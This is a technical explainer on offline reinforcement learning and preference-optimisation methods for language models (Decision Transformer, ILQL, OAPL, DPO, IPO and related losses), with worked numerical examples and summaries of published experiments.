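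The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over nine walking and running datasets, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning, then the leading method, averaged 63.9, and cloning averaged 46.4. On Atari, the Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning had comparable results in three of four games, but in Q*bert they scored 15 and 104 respectively. Chen and colleagues also tried cloning only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. With plentiful data, this could match or beat dedicated offline algorithms, but choosing the right percentage required running the policies in the environment, which an offline learner cannot do.

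The similarity to filtering is no accident. Suppose each response carries a tag, "good" or "bad". By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the tagged data and receives the "good" tag writes y with probability

P(y | x, good) = P(y | x) × P(good | x, y) / P(good | x).

This is weighted imitation again, where each answer's weight is its chance of earning the tag. If only A counts as good in the running example, the model always writes A when asked for a good answer, as it would after filtering. But it has trained on all ten answers, so it can still use what it learned about language from the five that weren't A.

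Conditioning can fail when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and −5 otherwise, while a safe action always gives 1. Every record with a total of 10 contains the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a total of 10 always gambles and averages −3.5. This problem matters little for a single response to a prompt, because nothing outside the model intervenes before the response is scored.

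Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested tags from the start of training. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens, with separate experiments for avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information and following the Python style guide. They used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of code and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. After training, the model generated text following a "good" tag.

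Ordinary pretraining gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and tagging reduced it to 0.0011. On tests of general ability, the tagged model mostly matched the ordinary one, except at writing correct code. Filtering removed unwanted text nearly as well as tagging and did better on code style, but it reduced general ability significantly more on two of the three tasks. Advantage-weighted regression reduced unwanted text only slightly, which is puzzling because a small enough β should make it behave like filtering. One difference is that filtering dropped whole documents, while the regression reweighted sentences.

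Tags also worked better when they were used throughout training than when they were added later. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags only in the last half, and 0.0023 with tags only in roughly the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues then had another model search for prompts that would provoke bad output. The tagged models did better than ordinary ones against these prompts, but their scores kept getting worse through all ten rounds of the search. As with the Reddit replies, the same scorer labelled the training data and measured the results.

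### Stitching trajectories together

Filtering and conditioning judge a trajectory as a whole, so they can miss a good step in a bad run. Value learning can use that step by *stitching*, which means joining good parts of different trajectories. Suppose a maze has two entrances, S and T, and the log contains 20 runs:

- Nine go from S to a junction J and then into a dead end, earning 0.
- Ten go from S to a side room, earning 0.3.
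- One goes from T to J and then to the exit, earning 1.

Nobody went all the way from S to the exit, but the log contains every step of that route. The table shows what each method's policy would earn starting from S.

| Method | Behaviour from S | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Copies the mix of recorded actions | 0.21 |
| Filtering | Copies the best run from S, to the side room | 0.3 |
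| One-step value learning | Values J at its recorded average, 0.1, and prefers the side room | 0.3 |
| Multi-step value learning | Values J by its best exit, goes to J and then out | 1 |

Multi-step value learning needs a maximum over actions, which on a fixed dataset favours overestimated ones. *Conservative Q-learning* adds a term to the loss that lowers the values of actions outside the data. For tokens, the term is

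−ln [exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)],

where a is the recorded token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the recorded token has a value of 1 and a token that nobody wrote has a value of 3, the fraction is only 0.12, and training raises the first value and lowers the second. This is the SFT loss with values in place of the network's usual outputs. With a large enough weight on the term, value learning therefore turns into imitation.

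*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. The method fits V(s) to the values of the recorded actions using a squared error with weight τ where the recorded value is above V(s) and 1 − τ where it is below. At J, nine recorded actions have a value of 0 and one has a value of 1. With τ = 0.5, the fit is the ordinary average, 0.1. With τ = 0.9 it rises to 0.5, which already ranks J above the side room, and with τ = 0.99 it reaches 0.92. As τ increases, the fit approaches the value of the best recorded action without a search for it.

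A second network learns Q(s, a) by fitting r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. This averages over possible next states, so one lucky transition does not make an action look good. Advantage-weighted regression then trains the final policy, with Q − V as the advantage.

Kostrikov and colleagues report that one-step methods do well on simple walking tasks but very poorly when a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze by stitching together parts of failed runs. In *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) apply the algebra behind DPO to control. They also argue that these mazes require multi-step value learning, because rewards are rare and the recorded runs are far from optimal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls difficulty with stitching the central limitation of the Decision Transformer.

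### Why a single response leaves little to stitch

Stitching works at J because runs from two entrances meet there. Text has no such junctions because the possible responses form a tree. Two responses may share an opening, as A and B do, but they never meet again once they differ.

Any complete path made of recorded steps is therefore itself a recorded response. The best response that stitching could assemble is already in the log, and filtering finds it directly. Learning values token by token can also create a problem that filtering doesn't have. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, imagine film reviews in which "The movie was" usually opens a positive review and "The movie wasn't" a negative one, but the most positive reviews also begin with "The movie wasn't". A one-step method values each opening by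 its average and picks "was". Multi-step value learning finds the best review, as does sorting whole reviews by score.

The argument assumes that every prefix is unrelated to every other, but a neural network doesn't treat them that way. If two solutions derive the same equation in different words, a network may represent them similarly, and training on the successful ending of one could help it continue the other. Reusing part of a response can also help. *Recycling Failures* (2026) describes a method that keeps the correct beginning of a failed maths solution and repairs the rest, and it was more accurate than the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline throughout training. But this is closer to editing than to stitching, since the repair has to fit that particular beginning.

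### Dialogue and tools

Conversations are more like mazes, because different paths can lead to the same state. Two customers can arrive at the same mood through different exchanges, and two series of edits by a coding agent can produce the same files. Levine gives the example of technical support in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*. One friendly expert calms an angry customer but gives the wrong answer, while another solves difficult problems but only with patient customers. Imitating the best conversations would copy what each expert did well in those situations. With value learning, a model could learn that a good mood makes a long repair more likely to succeed. It could then calm the angry customer before solving the problem, although neither expert did both.

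The transcripts in this example are still worded differently, so the model has to recognise that they share the customer's mood. Levine expects pretraining to supply such concepts, but acknowledges that much of a conversation's state is hidden in the speakers' minds and that nobody knows how far pretraining reduces the data needed. Some tasks may have only a handful of complete conversations to learn from.

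Levine also co-authored the main test, Snell and colleagues' *implicit language Q-learning* (ILQL). ILQL fits Q and V to every token of the stored text, using the lopsided error plus the conservative term. It generates text without training a new policy, by multiplying an SFT model's probability for each next token by exp((Q − V)/β). The SFT model keeps the text fluent, and the multiplier favors tokens with higher estimated value.

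In one experiment, an agent asked a simulated partner questions about a hidden picture and lost 1 point for each turn until a program could identify the picture from the conversation. Two harsher scoring rules also penalised questions that led to a yes or no, or to any uninformative reply. All the models were based on the smallest GPT-2.

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
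|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered SFT | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One-step value learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

With the standard reward, ILQL was no better than filtering and barely better than SFT. Snell and colleagues explain that the recorded conversations were already close to ideal for that goal. ILQL gained a lot when the reward penalised something common in the data, but so did one-step value learning, which cannot stitch. Under the yes/no penalty, the one-step method accounts for 1.57 of the 1.91 points between filtering and ILQL. Under the wider penalty, it accounts for 1.50 of 2.56, so stitching could account for more of the gain there, though the comparison does not isolate its effect.

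Results on single Reddit comments give mixed support to the argument about trees. ILQL and the one-step method both avoided toxic comments completely, and they tied again when the reward was votes predicted by a model. When the reward was real votes, which are much noisier, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 and the one-step method 6.23. Multi-step learning evidently can help with a single response, even though the response has no junctions to exploit. ILQL also clearly beat the one-step method on a version of the word game Wordle built to need several steps of planning, and on real Wordle games posted online. ILQL took about twice as long to train as ordinary SFT.

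The case for stitching in dialogue is therefore plausible but has had little testing. The experiment used small models and a simulated partner, and the largest benefit came simply from learning values.

### Reasoning models and stale responses

Developers of reasoning models train on scored responses that are slightly out of date, often unintentionally, because one set of machines writes solutions while another updates the model. The usual algorithm, GRPO, is related to PPO. It scores several solutions to each problem and compares each score with the group's average, assuming that the solutions come from the current model. A common correction for older solutions multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the new version of the model to its probability under the old one, but these ratios become erratic as the two versions diverge.

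Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, drop the correction and return to the formula for π*, with the older version of the model, π_old, as the reference. Rearranged, it gives

β ln [π*(y | x) / π_old(y | x)] = r(x, y) − V*(x),

where V*(x) = β ln Z(x). Their method, OAPL, estimates V* from a group of G stored responses as

β ln [(1/G) × Σ exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β)]

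and trains the new model to make the two sides of the equation equal, by minimising the squared difference.

Suppose the old model solved a problem in two of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 1, the estimate of V* is 0.36. The target for a right answer is then 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the new model should be 1.9 times as likely as the old one to write it. Wrong answers should become 0.7 times as likely, and the success rate should rise from 25% to about 48%. Weighted imitation would aim for the same policy, but it would only copy wrong answers with less weight, whereas this method trains the model towards a specific target for each one. The target doesn't depend on which policy wrote the response, so training can use responses from older policies.

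In the coding experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to every training problem, and the team dropped problems with no correct solution. The model then trained on this fixed set for about 400 updates. The improved model wrote a second set for 4,000 of the problems and trained on that for four more passes. With about 200,000 solutions in total, the model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which had started from the same model and trained on about 650,000 solutions using a version of GRPO. The comparison somewhat favours OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

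On competition maths, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from a copy of itself, refreshed every 50 updates, beat one trained with GRPO on solutions at most one update old. Training stayed stable with a refresh every 100 updates. The model's output stayed varied, while the GRPO model's output became less varied. The advantage over GRPO generally persisted when each model had up to 256 attempts at a problem.

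The model had written all of these responses itself, at most one round earlier, and the first coding round used only problems it could already solve at least once in eight tries. A program also checked the answers, so there was no learned reward to exploit. Other developers are more cautious even with their own models' output. DeepSeek-V3.2's training, for example, deletes stored responses that the current model would be very unlikely to write.

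## Direct preference optimisation: training on comparisons without a reward model

Weighted imitation and value learning need a score for every response, but a preference dataset records only which of two responses was preferred. A developer could fit a reward model and use its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which instead trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

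### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, π*, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

This is hard to use by itself, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Call the winning response y_w and the losing one y_l. Both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels:

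r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β ln [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. Putting this difference into the usual reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives

L_DPO(π) = − Σ ln σ(β ln [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and the sum runs over all comparisons.

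The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is the policy's *implicit reward*, so one network serves as both policy and reward model. In the running example at β = 1, the true rewards of 1, 0 and −1 lead to a best policy of 0.757, 0.223 and 0.020, whose implicit rewards are 0.41, −0.59 and −1.59. Each is below the true reward by the missing ln Z, 0.59, so the gaps between them are still 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model can be written as β ln(π/π_ref) after a harmless shift by a constant for each prompt.

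### What each update does

For one comparison, a training step changes the policy's parameters in the direction

β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇ ln π(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π(y_l | x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The first term in the brackets is an SFT update on the winner, and the second is an SFT update on the loser in reverse. The factor in front is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong outcome, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more.

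This factor makes training stop when the implicit reward gap matches the recorded preferences. It starts at 0.5 because the policy starts equal to π_ref. Once A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, a win for A has a weight of 0.27 and a win for B a weight of 0.73. If A has won 73 of 100 comparisons, the updates then cancel, since 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. Without the weights, the 73 wins would always outweigh the 27, and the ratio of A's probability to B's would grow without limit. Rafailov and colleagues report that an unweighted version could make a model's output degenerate.

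### The case for DPO

PPO needs a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and usually another network to predict rewards, and it generates text throughout training. DPO needs only the two policies, and the reference policy's probabilities for the stored responses can be computed once in advance. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) point out in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that evaluating a stored response's probability also takes less computing than generating a new one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages over RLHF.

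DPO outperformed PPO in its first experiments. One used a classifier's sentiment scores for film reviews as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO earned more reward than PPO for a given KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On the Reddit summarisation task, with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. People who compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time.

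But the PPO baselines were not especially strong. People preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO had not improved much on its starting point. In a dialogue test, the team tried an existing PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature with which it beat a base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO. The experiments show that DPO can work well with almost no tuning, but not that it beats well-tuned PPO.

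Developers adopted DPO quickly. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) name Meta's Llama 3 and the first OLMo among the large projects that chose offline DPO. Olmo 3 still used it in 2025, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### The same step in control research

Researchers in control reached similar methods at about the same time. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, start from the assumption that a good policy acts more like the preferred clip than like the other one. They define the distance d between a policy and a clip as the average distance between the actions the policy would take and the recorded ones. Training then maximises

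ln σ(d_l − d_w),

where d_w is the distance to the preferred clip and d_l the distance to the other. This is DPO's logistic loss with distances in place of implicit rewards. It doesn't require people to judge a clip by adding up rewards.

An and colleagues noticed that the score depends only on the difference between the two distances, so a policy can move away from both clips without lowering its score. To correct this, they multiply d_l by a number λ below 1. With λ = 0.5, distances of 1 and 2 give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, but distances of 11 and 12 give −5, so drifting away from both clips now lowers the score. DPO has the same drawback but doesn't include this correction.

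The method has no reward model, but it does train a second network, a preference predictor, on 100 to 500 human comparisons per task. The predictor then labels pairs from a much larger log. On six walking and running datasets, the resulting policies averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for the better of two methods that learned a reward first and 85.1 for the better of two that had the true reward. On a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the method scored 75.7, compared with 52.6 for the better method with the true reward. Better knowledge of the goal cannot explain that gap, because the lower-scoring method had the true reward. An and colleagues suspect that value learning works poorly with the hand's 24 joints. The data also included human demonstrations, so staying close to recorded actions may have helped as much as the preferences did.

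Contrastive preference learning, from Hejna and colleagues, is closer to DPO in its algebra. It assumes that people judge clips by regret and that the best policy maximises reward plus α times its entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Under that objective, the optimal advantage of an action is

A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s).

Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed. Leaving out discounting, the predicted choice is therefore

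P(clip 1 wins) = σ(α Σ₁ ln π*(a | s) − α Σ₂ ln π*(a | s)),

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. Suppose α = 1 and a policy gives the recorded actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 in one two-step clip, and 0.1 and 0.2 in another. It then predicts that the first clip wins 97% of the time, and training adjusts the policy until such predictions match people's choices.

The regret assumption extends the method to long tasks. If people judged clips by summed rewards, the same substitution would leave extra terms for the values of each clip's start and end states, which usually differ between clips. Regret already includes those values, so no extra terms remain. DPO avoids the problem because it compares single responses to the same prompt. Replacing the entropy term with a KL penalty, and each clip with a single response, turns the contrastive loss into DPO's.

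Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons the method finds the best policy, provided people judge by regret. On robot manipulation from camera images, it matched methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. Hejna and colleagues also show that with a finite dataset many policies reach the same lowest loss, including some that favour actions absent from the data. They therefore add a term that keeps the policy near the recorded actions.

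### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose labellers in the running example compare only A and B, and A wins 73% of the time. At β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit gap is 1:

ln [π(A)/0.5] − ln [π(B)/0.4] = 1, so π(A)/π(B) = 1.25 × e ≈ 3.4.

The comparisons fix this ratio but place no limit on C.

| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss per comparison | KL from π_ref | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
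| 0.757, 0.223, 0.020 | 0.583 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 0.077, 0.023, 0.900 | 0.583 | 1.77 | −0.82 |

The first policy is the best one under the true reward and the second gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, yet DPO's loss is the same for both. Their KL divergences also differ by a factor of more than ten with no effect on the loss, although descriptions of DPO often say that its loss includes the KL penalty implicitly.

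RLHF is also affected by missing data, since a reward model trained on the same comparisons has no information about C. The second policy is the exact RLHF solution for a reward model that scores C five points above B. But a separate reward network would have to produce that extreme score, which the developer can inspect or limit. PPO also applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy samples, including C, whereas DPO never evaluates C during training.

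DPO therefore matches RLHF only when the data have broad coverage, meaning that comparisons link every response the policy might give, directly or through other responses. If labellers had also compared B with C, the loss would have fixed the ratio of B's probability to C's at 10.9. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, only the first policy would then have the lowest loss.

Realistic labels can make matters worse. Preference datasets usually contain one comparison for each pair, and after a single win for A, the loss keeps falling as the implicit gap grows. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.12. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.01, B one in a million and C the rest has a loss of about 0.0001, so the much worse policy fits the data better. Fisch and colleagues prove the general result for datasets in which every response appears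 in only one pair. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the losers' probabilities go to zero and the winners' don't, even if nearly all the probability goes to responses outside the data. A larger β slows training towards such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

The solution that training reaches depends on the network. If A, B and C each had their own adjustable score, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's alone. Starting from the SFT model, training would end with probabilities of 0.71, 0.21 and 0.09, which is a good result. But a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update meant for A and B also changes C's score.

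### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study a surprising effect they call *likelihood displacement*, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even as the DPO loss falls. This can happen because the loss only requires the log-probability of the dispreferred responses to fall faster. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

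A small example shows how training can make the preferred response less likely. A language model represents the context as one list of numbers and each possible next token as another. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the lists for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (2, 1), (3, 0) and (−2, 1), where the first number roughly measures denial. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context's list in the direction of their difference, (−1, 1). Half a step changes the three scores by −0.5, −1.5 and +1.5. If the probabilities were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 before, they are now 0.51, 0.02 and 0.47. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times. But "No" has lost over a third of its probability, and only "Yes" has become more likely. This happens because "No" and "Never" are so similar that subtracting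 their lists cancels most of what they share, leaving a difference that points towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely. Earlier researchers had attributed the drop to limited model capacity or interference between training examples, but neither is needed to explain these results.

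The effect can undo safety training. The team sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt in a set, marked refusals as better, and ran DPO. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make it refuse. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the comparison was much like one between "No" and "Never".

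To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. On a general preference dataset, groups of 512 pairs with higher scores always produced more displacement, while a count of the differences in wording did not predict it. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less. A human-labelled dataset of responses from many different models caused no displacement. DPO evidently works better on pairs whose responses clearly differ than on near-duplicates.

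DPO can improve a model even as it lowers the probability of the preferred responses. Developers often run SFT on these responses before DPO, so the reference policy already matches them closely, and almost any change lowers their average log-probability. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that summaries improved at first as this average fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further.

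### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In the same study, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO suffers from overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, as with PPO. With a weak penalty, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately.

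The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(a − b ln d), also described these curves. This fit is not strong evidence of a shared law, since a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The causes also partly differ, because PPO finds responses that the reward model overrates, while DPO can move probability to unseen responses without evaluating them. When the team trained a small network on one comparison between two action sequences in a toy task, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

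Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was related to summary quality, so developers need someone to judge the model's actual output to know when to stop training. Part of the decline came from the models' tendency, especially among smaller ones, to use length as a proxy for quality. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

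### A finite target for the gap

One remedy is to stop the implicit gap from growing without limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − 1)².

Under IPO, the best implicit gap after a single win for A is 1, rather than infinity as under DPO. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, IPO's best gap is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. In the Reddit experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation.

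Fisch and colleagues point out that, because IPO's target is fixed, more evidence that one response is better than another can shrink the gap between them. Suppose A has beaten B once and B has beaten C once. IPO puts A two points above C. If A then also beats C directly, that comparison has a target of 1 as well, and the best fit to all three targets shrinks the gap between A and C to 1.33. IPO also leaves C's probability undetermined when labellers compare only A and B, because its loss still depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's.

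Agarwal and colleagues explain the advantage of the squared loss in a theory that covers most methods of this type. Let π* be the policy that minimises the chosen loss for every possible pair, and π one whose loss on the data distribution is within ε of that minimum. They prove that, averaged over prompts,

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) × Cε/c.

Here C measures how well the data cover π*, R limits how large the log-ratio gaps can become, and c is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises away from its minimum. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens out at large gaps. At β = 1, its curvature falls from 0.25 when the gap is 0 to 0.00005 when the gap is 10, so an error in a large gap barely affects the loss.

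They tested the prediction on the Reddit task with a 770-million-parameter model and a Gemini model as judge. DPO's logistic loss gave its best result after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whereas IPO's squared loss matched that result and maintained it. By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was about 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. At 73, e^R exceeds 10³¹, so the bound guarantees nothing for DPO in practice, but it does depend on the log-ratio gap, which is the quantity that went wrong. The experiment covers only one task and three values of β.

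The same framework allows other references. Dropping π_ref from the loss, as some later methods do, made the squared-loss results slightly but consistently worse. C remains in the bound whatever the loss or reference, so Agarwal and colleagues also recommend planning which responses to compare before collecting the labels.

### A stronger penalty

The chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues adds a second term to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. Write ρ for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), and let the added term be half the average of (ρ − 1)² over responses from π_ref. The steps that led to DPO then give

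r(x, y) = β(ρ + ln ρ) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels as before. The loss is the same as DPO's except that ρ + ln ρ replaces ln ρ, which is a one-line change in code.

The effect is clearest with the faulty reward model from earlier sections, which scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 3 after one lucky win for C. At β = 1, the policy answers C 53% of the time with the KL penalty alone and 23% with the combined penalty. A larger β would also have restrained the policy, so a fair comparison would use a stronger KL penalty.

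| Penalty | True reward, faulty reward model | True reward, accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1 | −0.17 | 0.74 |
| KL, β = 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| KL plus chi-squared, β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The combined penalty does slightly better than the KL penalty at β = 2 in both columns because it acts mainly on C, whose probability rises by the largest factor.

Huang and colleagues prove that the new loss needs only single-policy coverage. They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO, a popular fix, does not achieve this in general. The guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They show that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, single-policy coverage alone is not enough for any method.

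If labellers compare only A and B, the new loss, like DPO, has solutions that nearly always answer C. But such a policy would need an implicit reward for C about 14 points above B's, compared with 5 under DPO, so a reasonable limit on the size of rewards rules it out more easily.

### Bringing the reward model back

Fisch and colleagues keep DPO's offline training but restore the reward model. They first fit a reward model r to the comparisons, then train the policy so that its implicit gaps match the reward model's, by minimising

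[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))]².

A reward model gives finite scores, so the target gap is never infinite. The two responses also don't need a human label. In the running example, a developer could add pairs of A and C, and the reward model's scores, which may be wrong, would determine how often the policy gives C.

To allow for that, Fisch and colleagues also use a set of reward models and seek the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference policy across that set. They can train a large network on this pessimistic objective by matching each batch of examples to whichever reward model best fits the policy and adding a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π).

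They tested the idea on Reddit summaries, varying the share of training pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. A separate reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the versions that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, the version with a single reward model did best.

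The set's success depended on how the team built it. They trained each of the five models on data with a different length bias, which was the bias that the experiment varied. A set made from different stages of one model's training brought no benefit. Developers who don't know which bias to expect would find it harder to choose a useful set. On a general helpfulness dataset with no added bias, the set-based method did only slightly better than DPO, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons and losing 46.9%.

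## Does generating fresh responses help, and why?

The response pairs that DPO trains on can be newly generated. A developer can have the model write several responses to a prompt, use a reward model or a program to pick a better and a worse one, and train on that pair. Iterative DPO generates new responses once per round, often after a full pass through a set of prompts, while online DPO does so before every update. Both usually outperform DPO trained on a fixed dataset, even when that dataset is the reward model's only source of preference data.

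### How large the gap is

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the loss fixed and varied how often they refreshed the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from a copy of the model, which they synced with the trained model after a set number of training steps. In the offline runs they never updated the copy, so every response came from the starting model.

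In the maths runs, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one. In the chat runs, an existing reward model scored the responses to 1,000 prompts, and each pair combined the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and length-corrected win rates on the chat test AlpacaEval, with two different GPT-4 models as judges. It also includes GRPO, the usual algorithm for reasoning models, for comparison.

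| Training | Responses refreshed | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

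Refreshing the responses roughly doubled the gain on Math500 and added 20 to 30 points on AlpacaEval. The frequency of refreshes mattered much less. In maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing every update, although chat training was unstable at that interval. Occasional refreshes are also convenient because many machines can generate the next batch of responses in parallel.

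The chat figures need some caution because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the model's responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore used a length-corrected reward to choose which version of each model to test. Online training on chat alone also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. In the maths runs, the model's choice of next token became much less varied whenever training used refreshed responses.

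In an earlier controlled study, Tang and colleagues (2024) found an advantage for online methods. According to Song and colleagues, Tang's team tested several possible causes and concluded that sampling from the current policy was indispensable.

The advantage does not always appear. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on its own responses in several European languages, using a reward model trained on English preferences. On Danish tasks, offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps optimising against the reward model's live scores and so amplifies that model's biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once. This explanation is plausible, but a half-point difference in one language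 is weak evidence for it. The online runs also chose each pair from 16 responses per prompt, compared with 64 in the offline runs, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the result suggestive.

In another of their experiments, training EuroLLM offline on its own responses produced an average gain of 0.4 points across seven languages, compared with 0.2 with responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model probably wrote worse responses, so quality may explain part of this small difference.

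Model size and the choice of test matter too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models, using school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. With 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 32.5% of the test problems and offline DPO solved 34.0%. With 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO solved 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, perhaps because the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes. On a harder set of competition problems, the same two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li concludes that the methods differ mainly where the score depends on giving the answer in the required format.

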